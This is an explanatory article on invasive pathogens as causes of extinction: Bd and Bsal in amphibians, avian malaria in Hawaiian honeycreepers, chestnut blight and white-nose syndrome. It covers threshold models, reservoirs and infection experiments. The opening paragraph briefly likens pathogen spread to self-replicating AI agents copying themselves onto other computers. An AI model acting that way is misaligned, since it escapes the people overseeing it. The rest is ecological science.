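# Invasive pathogens as a cause of extinction: chytrid fungus, avian malaria and chestnut blight

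## The diseases, their hosts and what counts as extinction

An invasive pathogen is a disease-causing organism that has spread, usually with human help, to a region where it did not previously occur. Some have wiped out a once common species in forests, ponds and caves within a few years, and biologists hold several of them responsible for extinctions. The best-known cases are two skin fungi of amphibians, a malaria parasite of birds in Hawaii, a bark fungus of chestnut trees and a skin fungus of hibernating bats. None of these organisms benefits when its host disappears, and nobody released them to cause extinctions. They are therefore relevant to how far something that only copies itself and spreads can go towards destroying a species. The same question arises about self-replicating AI, meaning an AI agent that can copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

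### The pathogens

*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, is a fungus that lives in the skin of amphibians. It is a chytrid, one of a group of microscopic fungi that mostly live in wet soil and fresh water. *Amphibian chytridiomycosis* (Van Rooij, Martel and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-stage life cycle. A zoospore, a swimming cell with a single tail, settles on the skin, absorbs its tail, builds a wall and pushes a tube into the outer layers. It then grows there into a zoosporangium, a sac that divides its contents into new zoospores and releases them into the water. In culture at 22 °C the cycle takes four to five days. Bd grows best between 17 and 25 °C and stops growing at 28 °C. By 2015 biologists had found it on at least 520 species of frogs, toads, salamanders and newts. The disease it causes, chytridiomycosis, disturbs breathing and water balance, both of which depend on the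 skin in amphibians. Biologists identified the fungus only in the late 1990s, after frogs had vanished from protected forests in Central America and Australia for no visible reason. *Geographic risk assessment of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans invasion in Costa Rica* dates Bd's emergence to the 1970s, some twenty years before it was identified.

A related fungus, *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* or Bsal, grows best at 10 to 15 °C, still grows at 5 °C and dies at 25 °C. It produces both swimming and floating spores. According to *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians*, the floating spores stay infective in pond water for more than 30 days. A stable population of fire salamanders in the south of the Netherlands began to collapse in 2010, and only 4% of it remained by 2013, when researchers isolated Bsal from dead animals. In laboratory tests on 35 amphibian species,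 no frog or toad caught the infection, while most infected European salamanders and newts died within two to three weeks. However, Böning, Lötters and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistent Strategies to Mitigate the Effects of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans, Europe*, report Bsal in captive frogs and think that frogs may help to carry it. They count more than 130 outbreaks in the wild, all in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, and know of none in the United States. About 71% of the European samples came from those four countries, so the recorded distribution partly reflects where people have looked.

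More than 50 species of the single-celled parasite *Plasmodium* cause malaria in birds. The species in Hawaii is *Plasmodium relictum*, and its main victims are the honeycreepers, small forest songbirds found only there. *Management of avian malaria in populations of high conservation concern* (Miranda Paez, Chalkowski and colleagues, 2022) describes how the parasite moves between two hosts. A biting mosquito injects the parasite into a bird, where it multiplies in tissues such as the liver and spleen and then in red blood cells. Some of the parasites in the blood cells become sexual forms. The next mosquito swallows these with the blood, they mate in its gut, and their offspring move to its salivary glands. A vector is an animal that carries a pathogen from one host to another, and Hawaii had no suitable one for this parasite until ships brought the southern house mosquito, *Culex quinquefasciatus*,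 in 1826. Before then, migrating shorebirds and waterfowl had probably carried the parasite to the islands for thousands of generations without consequence.

Nobody recorded when malaria began to circulate in the native forest birds. *Transcriptome assembly and differential gene expression of the invasive avian malaria parasite* reports that researchers first saw the parasite in the birds' blood in the late 1930s and confirmed it as a cause of death only in the 1950s. The mosquito had been present for a century before anyone documented the disease, so anyone who attributes a bird's disappearance in that period to malaria has to infer that the parasite was there.

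Chestnut blight is caused by *Cryphonectria parasitica*, a fungus native to East Asia that enters trees through wounds and growth cracks in the bark. It kills a patch of bark, called a canker, which widens until it encircles the stem and everything above it dies. The cankers release two kinds of spore. According to *Commodity risk assessment of Acer palmatum plants grafted on Acer davidii*, rain splashes one kind a few metres, and birds, insects and dust can carry it much further, while wind carries the other kind hundreds of metres. Rigling and Prospero (2018), in *Cryphonectria parasitica, the causal agent of chestnut blight*, list the American, European, Chinese and Japanese chestnuts as major hosts and oaks and maples as incidental ones. The first American record is from New York City in 1904. The USDA Forest Service's *Scientists work to create blight-resistant chestnut* (2023) estimates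 that the blight killed about 4 billion American chestnuts in the first half of the twentieth century. The fungus had reached Italy by 1938 and later spread to most of continental Europe. It does not infect the roots, and the American chestnut's present status depends on this.

White-nose syndrome is a disease of hibernating bats caused by the fungus *Pseudogymnoascus destructans*, which grows between 1 and 20 °C. Isidoro-Ayza, Lorch and Klein (2024) explain in *The skin I live in* that this range lets the fungus grow on bats during torpor, when they cool to roughly the temperature of their cave for two or three weeks at a time and most of their immune defences shut down. The cold protects them from ordinary germs of mammals, which cannot multiply in a body near 5 °C, but not from this fungus. Its spores reach the bats in autumn, from the cave or from other bats, and germinate on the skin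 during torpor. By spring the fungus has shed new spores, which survive in the cave through the summer until the bats return. The disease was first reported in Albany County, New York, in February 2006. By 2024 it had reached 40 US states and 9 Canadian provinces, and some species had declined by more than 95%.

### What keeps a disease going when its victims are scarce

A pathogen can persist after killing most of its hosts if it has a reservoir, meaning a host species, life stage or environment that sustains it while a more vulnerable host declines. Caves are a reservoir for the fungus that causes white-nose syndrome, so the last few bats to enter are still exposed to it. Bd persists in tadpoles, which carry it on their mouthparts and seldom die of it, and in two species traded worldwide, the North American bullfrog and the African clawed frog. Some Asian newts can shed Bsal for at least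 five months without falling ill. The blight fungus can live on recently dead chestnut wood.

In Hawaii the birds themselves are the reservoir, and introduced birds are estimated to infect mosquitoes almost as readily as native ones. Biologists had supposed that native birds infected most of the mosquitoes because they carry more parasites in their blood. Seidl, Parise and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship* by letting mosquitoes feed on infected canaries and then measuring parasites in the blood of wild birds. Native species carried on average eight times as many parasites as introduced ones, but the estimated share of mosquitoes that would develop a spreading infection after biting them was 24%, against 20% for introduced species. The researchers found malaria at 63 of the 64 sites where they had sampled more than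 eight birds. Transmission also occurs in places with no native birds, so malaria would persist in a forest after the last honeycreeper there had died.

### Hosts with no history of the disease

The same pathogens do far less damage where they come from. Chestnut blight has little effect on Chinese and Japanese chestnuts in East Asia, according to *Forecasting of Airborne Conidia Quantities and Potential Insect Associations of Cryphonectria parasitica*. Bsal has lived on Asian newts since at least 1861, the date of the oldest infected museum specimen, and the field survey in *Lack of variations in the salamander chytrid fungus, Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* found no apparent deaths from it in Japan. European bats have coexisted with the white-nose fungus for millennia. In an experiment, a European strain of that fungus made American little brown bats as ill as the American strain did.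 The difference therefore seems more likely to come from the bats or their winter quarters than from a change in the fungus.

Natural selection favors hosts that survive infection, so a population that has lived with a pathogen for many generations descends mostly from animals or trees that could cope with it. A population that has never been exposed to the pathogen has not undergone this selection. Some of its members may carry helpful genetic variants by chance, but a small island population with little genetic variety may have none. Hawaii's forest birds evolved without malaria, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Saving Kauaʻi Forest Birds* gives the ʻiʻiwi, a honeycreeper, a 90% chance of dying after one bite from an infected mosquito.

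Hosts can cope with a pathogen through resistance, which limits the infection, or tolerance, which limits the damage from a given infection. A resistant animal carries few parasites or clears them, while a tolerant one may carry many and stay fairly well. Either helps the host, but tolerance is much worse for its neighbours because a tolerant host makes a good reservoir. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Miranda Paez and colleagues cite great tits in which certain immune-gene variants reduce the effects of malaria without preventing infection. They call this tolerance, but the original study has "resistance" in its title.

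A host's lack of shared history with a pathogen does not by itself determine how harmful the disease will be. Van Rooij and colleagues describe two competing hypotheses about how wildlife diseases emerge. Under the "novel pathogen" hypothesis, the organism arrives from elsewhere and infects hosts with no experience of it. Under the "endemic pathogen" hypothesis, it was already present and became dangerous because of a change in the environment, the host or its own virulence. The prevailing view in 2015 was that Bd had been endemic in parts of its range and new in others. Introduced microbes that do not make their hosts ill attract little research, so the known cases are a biased sample and provide little evidence of how dangerous the average introduction is.

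### Five meanings of extinction

News reports and even scientific papers use "extinct" for quite different losses.

- **Local extinction** is the disappearance of a species from one place while it survives elsewhere. White-nose syndrome has wiped out whole hibernating colonies of bat species that persist in other caves. For a country or region, the Red List, the international register of threatened species, has a category "Regionally Extinct".
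- **Extinction in the wild** means, in the definition by IUCN (2001), the International Union for Conservation of Nature, that a species survives only in captivity, in cultivation or as a naturalised population well outside its past range. In 2024 the *IUCN Red List* placed ten species of *Partula*, a genus of tree snails, in this category.
- **Global extinction** requires "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Observers can seldom watch that happen, but they did with the Polynesian snail *Partula turgida*, whose last known members died in London Zoo.
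- **Presumed extinction** is the usual substitute. IUCN asks for exhaustive surveys throughout the historic range, at the right times of day and year and over a period that suits the life cycle, all without a single find. The golden toad of Costa Rica, last seen in 1989, is an example. Where doubt remains, assessors can leave a species in the category Critically Endangered and add the tag "Possibly Extinct", which NECCA's *IUCN Red List*, a guide by Greece's environment agency, describes.
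- **Functional extinction** is survival in numbers or forms too reduced for a species to play its former ecological role. It is not a Red List category. The standard example is the American chestnut, of which some 431 million stems are still alive by the estimate in *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations*. They are seedlings and shoots from surviving root collars. They rarely flower, and the blight nearly always returns before they produce viable seed.

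Whether chestnut blight counts as a cause of extinction depends on how extinction is defined. The American chestnut still grows in Appalachian forests, but it no longer shapes forests from Maine to Georgia as it once did, and almost no new generation is replacing the old roots. A count limited to global extinctions would leave out this loss.

### Sole, main and contributing cause

"Disease caused the extinction" can mean that disease was the sole cause, sufficient by itself; the main cause, which did more harm than any other; or a contributing cause, perhaps a small one. Many extinct species had also lost habitat or faced new predators, so a list of extinctions in which disease played any part will be much longer than a list of those in which disease was enough by itself. Removing the pathogen would have saved a species if disease was the sole cause, but might have changed nothing if disease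 was only a contributing cause.

The collapse of the Dutch fire salamanders comes close to the first meaning, at the scale of one population. Their numbers had been stable, and tests ruled out Bd and the known viral and bacterial diseases of amphibians. The chestnut is a slightly less simple case. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) traces the start of its decline to ink disease, which was killing trees in the southern part of the range from the early 1800s, and describes blight as the final blow. Blight was still the main cause by a wide margin across most of the range, but in the south the species was already declining when blight arrived. A parasitic infection killed the last captive *Partula turgida* snails after other causes had removed the species from its natural habitat, so disease accounts for the final deaths but very little of the decline.

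Hawaii is the hardest case to classify. *Transcriptional response of individual Hawaiian Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes* calls malaria "one of the main causal factors" in the loss or endangerment of several honeycreepers, alongside habitat changes and introduced mammals and other vertebrates. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service lists 39 of 56 honeycreeper species as extinct, 23 of them since mosquitoes arrived in 1826. If both figures rest on the same list of species, the other 16 went extinct before mosquitoes arrived, so malaria cannot have contributed to their loss. Malaria could have contributed to the 23 later extinctions, but their dates alone don't show that it did.

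### Which evidence answers which question

Researchers can use mathematical models to establish whether, and under what conditions, a disease could eliminate its host, but not whether it did so in a particular place. Infection experiments show that a pathogen kills a particular species at a known dose and temperature. Field records are needed to establish whether wild animals meet such doses, and the most useful are those that show the pathogen arriving before the deaths began. Comparisons between places are the closest substitute for an experiment in nature. Hawaiian mountains allow such a comparison because the upper slopes are too cold for avian malaria to spread.

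Some evidence is used mainly to test a rival explanation or to trace a pathogen's route. Climate records can show whether unusual weather explains a die-off as well as a fungus does. Genomes indicate where a pathogen came from and roughly when it spread, while trade records show what could have carried it and whether an import ban came in time. Old forest surveys record how abundant the trees were before the disease, and later surveys of the same places show whether any survived. Breeding trials and studies of survivors show whether resistance can return.

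Global counts of extinctions attributed to disease add up judgements about individual species. Those judgements are only as reliable as the case studies behind them, and few species left the specimens, dates and dead bodies needed for a firm conclusion.

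## Models of when a disease can eliminate its host

The simplest epidemic model predicts that a lethal disease will die out before it kills all of its hosts. Biologists who attribute an extinction to disease therefore have to explain which assumption of that model did not hold.

### The threshold

The model divides a population into susceptible hosts, whose number is S, and infected hosts, whose number is I. Two equations describe how these numbers change over time t, measured in days:

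dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − αI

The transmission rate β is the rate at which one infected host infects any particular susceptible host. Infected hosts die at rate α, so each survives 1/α days on average. N is the number of hosts before the disease arrives. The model leaves out births, recoveries and deaths from other causes, which is reasonable for an outbreak that kills within a season.

The term βSI makes transmission density-dependent, so if the number of susceptible hosts in an area doubles, each infected host infects twice as many per day. This would happen among animals that move about and meet at random.

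When the first infected host arrives, nearly all N hosts are susceptible. It infects βN of them per day for 1/α days. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes in a fully susceptible population, so here R0 = βN/α. As hosts die, S falls and each infected host infects fewer others. The number of infected hosts grows only while βS > α, so the infection dies out when S is below α/β, the host-density threshold. Deredec and Courchamp (2003) note that field data have confirmed such thresholds and that biologists now treat them as almost an intrinsic property of infections of this kind.

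In a population of 1,000 frogs, with a transmission rate of 0.0003 per host per day and a death rate of 0.1 per day for infected frogs, the threshold is 0.1/0.0003, or 333 frogs, and R0 is 3. The epidemic continues after the number of susceptible frogs falls to 333, because about 300 infected frogs are still alive at that point. The infection spreads to about 270 more frogs before the last infected frog dies.

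To find how many survive, let D be the number of dead. Deaths accumulate at the rate αI, and dividing the first equation by this rate gives dS/dD = −(β/α)S. Susceptible frogs therefore decline exponentially with the number of deaths. Every infected frog eventually dies, so the final number of deaths is N minus the number of survivors, S(end). This gives the final-size equation:

S(end) = N × exp[−R0 × (1 − S(end)/N)]

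If R0 is 3, about 60 frogs survive. The equation predicts some survivors however large R0 is, because an exponential never reaches zero, but in a small population the predicted number may be less than one.

If a reservoir, such as tadpoles or a tolerant species, also infects each surviving frog at a rate of 0.01 per day, each frog faces about a ninth of the risk it faced at the height of the epidemic. After a year the expected number of survivors is 60 × exp(−3.65), or about 1.5, and there is roughly a one in five chance that none are left. After two years the expected number is 0.04. The population would have survived without the reservoir, even though the reservoir killed only about 60 frogs and the epidemic killed 940.

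A pathogen can drive a host population extinct if the force of infection, the daily risk of infection for each susceptible host, does not fall to zero as infected hosts become scarce. *When chytrid fungus invades* (Wilber, Johnson and Briggs, 2018) takes this general criterion from a 2005 review by de Castro and Bolker.

### Reservoirs and survival outside the host

A reservoir meets that criterion most directly, because its numbers do not depend on the vulnerable host. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on a contagious facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, reports no known case in which a pathogen confined to one host species had driven that species extinct. In the extinctions the paper attributes to disease, the pathogen usually had at least one other host on which it had little effect. This pattern fits the threshold argument well, but it would also appear if biologists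 had failed to notice specialised pathogens that vanished with their hosts.

A tolerant life stage can help the host as well as the pathogen. Louca, Lampo and Doebeli (2014), in *Assessing host extinction risk following exposure to Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, modelled a frog population whose tadpoles tolerate Bd. The tadpoles sustained the fungus, but they also replaced some of the adults it killed.

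A pathogen that survives outside its host has a similar effect to a reservoir species, but how long the effect lasts depends on the pathogen. Wilber, Johnson and Briggs cite laboratory work in which Bd zoospores survived for up to seven weeks in sterilised lake water and twelve weeks in sterilised moist sand. Measured death rates imply an average life of one to fifteen days, depending on temperature. Zoospores may die sooner in natural water, where tadpoles and water fleas eat them. Without new zoospores, the pool would be nearly empty long before the end of the year in the example above, so the long-lasting risk from Bd has to come mostly from animals that keep shedding the fungus. The white-nose fungus depends much less on living hosts because its spores survive in caves from one winter to the next.

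A pathogen that multiplied outside its hosts would be more dangerous still. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Infection-induced host extinction*, add the concentration of pathogen in the environment to the susceptible-infected model and let the pathogen reproduce there. They find that it can then eliminate its host even when transmission between hosts is density-dependent, provided that it also reduces the survival and breeding of infected hosts enough. But their baseline values for frogs do not lead to extinction. The frogs need about 0.09 births per head per day to persist, well below the assumed rate of 0.55. Even if infected frogs could not breed at all, the required rate would be only 0.41. The model also relies on Bd growing on decaying matter, and Wilber, Johnson and Briggs found no evidence that it does so in nature. The model shows that some pathogen could eliminate its host in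 this way, but it gives little reason to think that Bd has done so.

### When transmission does not depend on density

Some animals, such as those that live in groups of constant size or seek each other out to mate, have about the same number of contacts however rare they become. Transmission is then frequency-dependent, which means the risk to a susceptible host depends on the proportion of hosts that are infected. The term βSI becomes β′SI/(S + I), where β′ is the number of infectious contacts that each infected host makes per day, and R0 becomes β′/α. Because R0 no longer depends on population size, there is no threshold.

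If β′ is 0.3 per day in the worked example, R0 is still 3 and the epidemic begins in the same way. But the infected frogs keep finding the remaining susceptible ones, and the expected number of susceptible frogs falls below one after about 58 days, even without a reservoir. Culling would lower R0 only if transmission were density-dependent, so a wrong guess about the type of transmission could lead managers to kill animals for no benefit.

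Insects that carry disease can produce the same pattern. A mosquito needs roughly the same number of blood meals whether birds are common or rare, so if mosquitoes stay abundant while birds decline, each surviving bird may be bitten more often. In Hawaii, introduced birds also feed the mosquitoes that carry avian malaria, which can keep mosquitoes abundant as native birds decline.

Experiments do not support a simple rule about which diseases follow which pattern. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reviews several. In white campion, a wildflower, pollinating insects deposited more spores of a smut fungus when a larger proportion of plants was infected, regardless of density, as expected for a disease that insects carry. A sexually transmitted mite of ladybirds, however, spread faster at high density, because crowded ladybirds mated with more partners. In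 meal moths, transmission of a bacterium and a virus rose with the density of susceptible insects but fell with the density of infectious corpses, which fits neither pattern.

For Bd, the best evidence comes from the mountain yellow-legged frog of California, which Wilber, Knapp and colleagues studied in *Resistance, tolerance and environmental transmission dynamics determine host extinction risk* (2017). They put uninfected adults into outdoor tanks at four densities, with four tanks for each, and added five infected tadpoles to every tank. They then measured the fungus on every animal every four to seven days for 74 days. A model with density-dependent contact fit the infections better than one with frequency-dependent contact, and adding a pool of zoospores in the water to the model improved the fit further. So rarity probably gives this frog some protection, though less than the simplest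 model predicts. Nobody yet knows whether the result applies to other amphibians.

The Tasmanian devil is the usual example of the opposite case. Devils transmit their cancer by biting, often during mating, and they keep doing so when they are rare. Some modellers predicted their extinction. *Slow-fast dynamics in a planar parasite--host model with an extinction singularity* (2026) contrasts those predictions with later work suggesting that devils may coexist with the disease at low density, partly because they now mature and breed earlier. Frequency-dependent transmission removes the threshold but does not necessarily drive the host extinct.

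### Fast epidemics and small populations

The 60 survivors in the worked example are far fewer than the 333 at the threshold. Maslov and Sneppen (2017) examine this overshoot in *Severe population collapses and species extinctions in multi-host epidemic dynamics*. If births continued and the disease became permanent, the susceptible population would settle near N/R0, since each infected host would then infect exactly one other. The first epidemic reduces it to roughly N × exp(−R0). If R0 is 10 and every infection is fatal, the long-term level is a tenth of the original population, while the first epidemic leaves about one host in 20,000. In a population of 1,000, the expected number of survivors falls below one once R0 exceeds about 7.

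Maslov and Sneppen cite an experiment in which a newly introduced virus reduced a bacterial population about 100,000-fold. The population then recovered to around a tenth of its starting level. Bacteria can recover from such a collapse because there are so many of them, but a collapse of that size would eliminate an island bird or frog species with a few hundred adults.

Overshoot becomes much worse when a second species shares the disease. Suppose that the 1,000 frogs live beside 1,000 animals of another species, which recover with immunity after being infectious for about 17 days on average. These animals infect each other and the frogs at the same rate of 0.0003, but the frogs do not infect them. R0 within this second species is 5. In Maslov and Sneppen's model, the fractions of frogs that escape each source of infection multiply, so about exp(−3) × exp(−5) of the frogs escape both, leaving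 an expected 0.35 frogs. The tolerant species loses no animals, and it need not remain infected after the outbreak, because a single epidemic can eliminate the frogs. In one of their simulations, the vulnerable host collapsed to extinction levels even though an infected individual passed the disease to only 0.1 others of its own species.

Chance affects both whether an epidemic starts and whether the infection persists afterward. When one infected host arrives in a new population, the probability that an epidemic follows is about 1 − 1/R0, a standard result set out in *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*. With R0 at 3, about one introduction in three fails because the first infected animal or its few contacts happen to infect nobody else. A population that escaped Bd may therefore have been resistant or just lucky. An infection can also fade out after an epidemic.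 If there is no reservoir nearby, the host is then free of the disease, but *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats* points out that a reservoir can reinfect the vulnerable species later.

The survivors are at risk simply because there are so few of them. A drought or a run of bad breeding years that would hardly have affected 1,000 frogs can wipe out 60. Some species also suffer from an Allee effect, in which individuals survive or reproduce less well when they are few, for example because they cannot find mates. If this population needed 100 frogs to replace its losses, the 60 survivors would decline to extinction after the last infected frog had died. Disease would be the main cause, even though the last frogs would be uninfected. Small population size is the most widely reported driver of disease-induced extinction in nature.

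### Do pathogens evolve to spare their hosts?

A common argument against disease as a cause of extinction is that a pathogen needs its host to survive, so natural selection should make it less deadly. The formula R0 = βN/α partly supports this, because a strain that kills more slowly (lower α) infects more hosts if its transmission rate (β) stays the same.

Deadlier strains often transmit faster, because a frog with more fungus on its skin is more likely to die and also releases more zoospores. A strain that kills infected frogs at 0.3 per day and transmits at 0.0006 has an R0 of only 2, against 3 for the milder strain in the worked example. But among 1,000 susceptible frogs, the deadlier strain's infections grow at a rate of 0.3 per day, while the milder strain's grow at 0.2. After ten days, one infection has become about 20 with the deadlier strain and 7 with the milder one. The milder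 strain grows faster only when fewer than 667 susceptible frogs are left.

*High host density favors greater virulence* (2011) reaches the same conclusion with a model of the early stage of an epidemic that includes chance and mutation. More lethal strains become more frequent as host density rises. In the paper's example, they become the majority only if they also transmit better, and greater lethality by itself gives a strain no advantage. Newly exposed populations are often dense, so selection can favour the deadlier strain when the host is most vulnerable, and few hosts may be left by the time it favours the milder one.

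Selection is weaker still when the pathogen lives mainly in a reservoir. If most infections come from tolerant animals, killing an occasional vulnerable one barely reduces a strain's spread. Maslov and Sneppen describe a pathogen that would benefit from killing the predators of its main host, because it would then have more hosts to infect.

Selection favours whichever strain spreads best at the moment, even if its spread will eventually leave no hosts for any strain. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) note that extinction occurs readily in epidemic models with frequency-dependent transmission, but typically occurs in density-dependent models only with some additional factor, such as an Allee effect.

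The argument for mildness is stronger when a pathogen is spread over many isolated populations. Wilber, Johnson and Briggs describe a model of the Mallorcan midwife toad that used infection experiments to estimate the virulence of two strains of Bd. The more virulent strain caused steep declines but tended to die out before the toads did. The less virulent strain, which infects these toads in the wild, could often coexist with them. A deadly strain can thus kill so many hosts that it disappears from a place, leaving a milder strain there. This process selects among existing strains, and it requires that the deadly strain has nowhere else to persist. Worldwide, however, the Bd lineage that is consistently most virulent in experiments is also the one that biologists hold responsible for declines on several continents.

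### Models that track the fungus on each animal

The simple model treats all infected hosts alike. This works badly for Bd, because a frog with a light infection may survive for years, while one with a heavy infection usually dies. The chance of survival drops sharply once the load (the amount of fungus on an animal) passes a level that differs between species.

Briggs, Knapp and Vredenburg (2010), in *Enzootic and epizootic dynamics of the chytrid fungal pathogen of amphibians*, built a model to explain why Bd eliminated some populations of yellow-legged frogs in California's Sierra Nevada while others persisted with the infection. The model tracks the fungal load on each frog. Each frog releases zoospores in proportion to its load, and these either die in the water or settle on a frog, including the one they came from. In a crowded lake, zoospores accumulate, frogs become reinfected faster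 than they can shed the fungus, and loads climb to lethal levels. Where frogs are sparse, loads can stay low enough for them to survive and even lose the infection. The model can therefore produce either extinction or coexistence without any difference in susceptibility, virulence or climate.

Wilber, Johnson and Briggs report that, in this model, culling frogs before the fungus arrived did little to prevent extinction.

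Wilber and colleagues drew on the experiment with frogs in tanks. In their model, the pool of zoospores raised the risk of extinction, but resistance and tolerance influenced the outcome far more than transmission did. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that a frog's load x becomes b0 + b1x after one time step. If b1 is below 1, the load levels off at b0/(1 − b1). A resistant frog has a low b1. With b0 at 1, raising b1 from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the final load from 5 to 10. Now let the log-odds of survival be a0 − a1x, where a tolerant frog has a low a1. With a0 at 8 and a1 at 1, that doubling cuts survival per time step from 95% to 12%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a modest loss of resistance can turn a survivable infection into one that destroys a population.

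Temperature acts in these models by changing the infection load. In the Mallorcan study, one infected population was declining while the others were stable or growing. The measured effect of temperature on how quickly toads lost the infection could largely explain the difference.

*Living with the pathogenic chytrid fungus* presents a model of the harlequin toad *Atelopus cruciger*. In the model, whether the toads coexisted with Bd or died out depended more on how many young toads joined the population, and on how long zoospores survived, than on how deadly the infection was. This differs from the result for yellow-legged frogs but does not directly contradict it. In the Sierra Nevada, Bd can kill all the adult frogs in one to three months, and young frogs take several years to mature, so new adults cannot replace them in time and the adults' own defences matter most. A population that produces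 enough young toads each year can withstand heavy mortality. Conservationists therefore cannot assume that the most important factor in one species is also the most important in another.

### What models cannot establish about a real extinction

Models require parameter values that are seldom available for a species that has disappeared. Even for the well-studied yellow-legged frog, *Using stochastic epidemiological models to evaluate conservation strategies for endangered amphibians* tests rates of encounter with zoospores ranging from one-millionth to one per frog per day. With such a wide range to choose from, a modeller can often match a decline without having identified its cause.

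A reservoir, frequency-dependent transmission and a large overshoot can each reduce a population of 1,000 frogs to zero within a couple of years. Counts of the frogs over time would not reliably show which mechanism was responsible, and they might fit a drought equally well. Data from the last stage of the decline would help most, because the models differ mainly in what happens when hosts are scarce, but very few animals are left to count by then.

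Simplifying a model's mathematics can also produce misleading predictions of extinction. *Stochastic spatial models of plant diseases* examines a method that simplifies the interactions between neighbouring plants. The simplified version predicts that a sterilising disease can eliminate its host, but the paper concludes that the full model probably does not allow this on an infinite grid. Models may also overestimate the risk of extinction if they assume that hosts cannot adapt. In *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, a study of whether hosts can adapt fast enough to survive a new disease, the risk was generally higher in simulations without adaptation.

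In *Disease and the dynamics of extinction*, McCallum (2012) accepts that invading diseases can in theory cause extinctions, but finds relatively few past extinctions that biologists can attribute to disease beyond doubt. He also stresses that firm evidence is hard to gather after an extinction.

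## Infection experiments on frogs, salamanders, birds and bats

A fungus found on a dead frog may have killed it, or may have grown on it when it was already dying of something else. To find out which, researchers expose healthy animals to the suspected pathogen, keep others in the same conditions without it, and compare what happens.

### Koch's postulates and the frog fungus

The usual standard of proof comes from the German physician Robert Koch, who developed it in the 1880s in his work on tuberculosis. Koch's postulates require researchers to:

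1. find the organism in animals with the disease and not in healthy ones;
2. grow it in pure culture, free of other organisms;
3. cause the disease by giving the culture to a healthy animal;
4. recover the same organism from that animal.

Biologists no longer insist on its absence from healthy animals, because tolerant hosts carry it too.

Berger, Speare and colleagues (1998), in *Chytridiomycosis causes amphibian mortality associated with population declines in the rain forests*, described the disease from frogs that had died in Queensland and Panama. They saw large numbers of fungal sacs in the outer skin, mainly on the toes and belly. They found no virus, and they found no bacterial species in more than 44% of the sick and dead frogs in any wild group. They also did not find the fungus in 28 museum specimens from Central American sites where frogs later declined. This is only modest evidence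 that the fungus was new there, because if one frog in ten had carried it, a sample of 28 would still contain no infected frogs about one time in twenty.

They then put six healthy captive-bred great barred frogs into water containing skin scrapings from a dead, infected frog. Within 10 to 18 days, one had died and the researchers had put down the other five, which were close to death. Eight controls stayed healthy. Four of them had sat in water that had also held infected scrapings but had been filtered to remove the fungus. Most viruses and dissolved poisons would have passed through the filter, so neither was a likely cause. The filter would have removed bacteria, so the trial did not rule them out. The team called the trial preliminary because the scrapings were unpurified. Their attempts to culture the fungus from frozen tissue had failed.

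The mycologist Joyce Longcore and two veterinary pathologists isolated the missing culture of the fungus from a captive poison dart frog and named the species Bd in 1999. Healthy frogs exposed to cultured Bd developed the disease, and researchers recovered the fungus from them. This established that Bd kills frogs, but not that it had wiped out the frogs in the streams of Queensland and Panama.

### How Bd stops a frog's heart

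Skin fungi rarely kill vertebrates other than amphibians. Amphibians are more vulnerable because their skin regulates electrolytes as well as breathing and water balance (Rosenblum, Voyles and colleagues, 2010, *The Deadly Chytrid Fungus*). Electrolytes are dissolved salts, such as sodium and potassium, that nerves and muscles need to work. A frog's blood is much saltier than pond water, so salts constantly leak out and the skin has to pump sodium back in.

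Bd grows in skin that contains keratin, the tough protein in hair and nails. Tadpoles have keratin only in their mouthparts, which probably explains why so few die. In the captive colonies that Berger and colleagues examined, more than 90% of the great barred frogs died two to three weeks after changing into adult form, when keratin develops across the body.

Infected skin thickens, erodes and peels. In *Pathogenesis of Chytridiomycosis, a Cause of Catastrophic Amphibian Declines* (2009), Voyles, Young and colleagues measured the effects of infection in Australian green tree frogs. In diseased frogs, the movement of electrolytes across the skin fell by more than half. Their blood plasma contained about 20% less sodium and about 50% less potassium than normal. Heart muscle needs the right balance of these salts inside and outside its cells to beat. The frogs died of asystolic cardiac arrest,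 in which the heart loses its electrical activity and stops beating.

Voyles and colleagues (2007) had already found evidence against another possible explanation for the low salt concentrations, that the frogs had absorbed too much water. The concentrations of urea and the blood protein albumin stayed stable in infected frogs, as did the proportion of red cells, whereas extra water would have diluted all three.

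In the 2009 study, the researchers also gave some sick frogs an electrolyte supplement. These frogs could move slightly and lived 20 hours longer than untreated ones, according to Mongabay's *Scientists uncover mystery of how frog plague kills its victims* (2009). The delay suggests that salt loss helps to kill frogs and is not just a by-product of dying. The delay was short, perhaps because the damaged skin was still leaking salt.

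The account is still incomplete because Bd also produces toxins that may affect several organs, and *Novel findings on the impact of chytridiomycosis on the cardiac function* describes the underlying process as unresolved. Salt loss also occurs outside the laboratory. *Pathophysiology in Mountain Yellow-Legged Frogs (Rana muscosa) during a Chytridiomycosis Outbreak* reports that wild Californian frogs with heavier infections had more disturbed fluid and electrolyte balance. In *Electrolyte imbalances and dehydration play a key role in Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans chytridiomycosis*, Sheley, Gray and colleagues (2023) implicate salt imbalance, along with dehydration, in deaths from Bsal as well.

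### Which amphibians Bsal kills

Martel, Spitzen-van der Sluijs and colleagues (2013), in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans sp. nov. causes lethal chytridiomycosis in amphibians*, isolated Bsal from the collapsing Dutch population of fire salamanders. When they infected healthy fire salamanders with the culture, the animals developed skin erosions and soon died.

*Recent introduction of a chytrid fungus endangers Western Palearctic salamanders* (Martel, Blooi and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger trial that tested how many other species were at risk. The trial included 10 species of frogs and toads, 24 of salamanders and newts, and one caecilian, a limbless burrowing amphibian. The researchers exposed each animal to 5,000 zoospores for 24 hours, then checked it daily for at least four weeks and swabbed its skin weekly to measure the infection.

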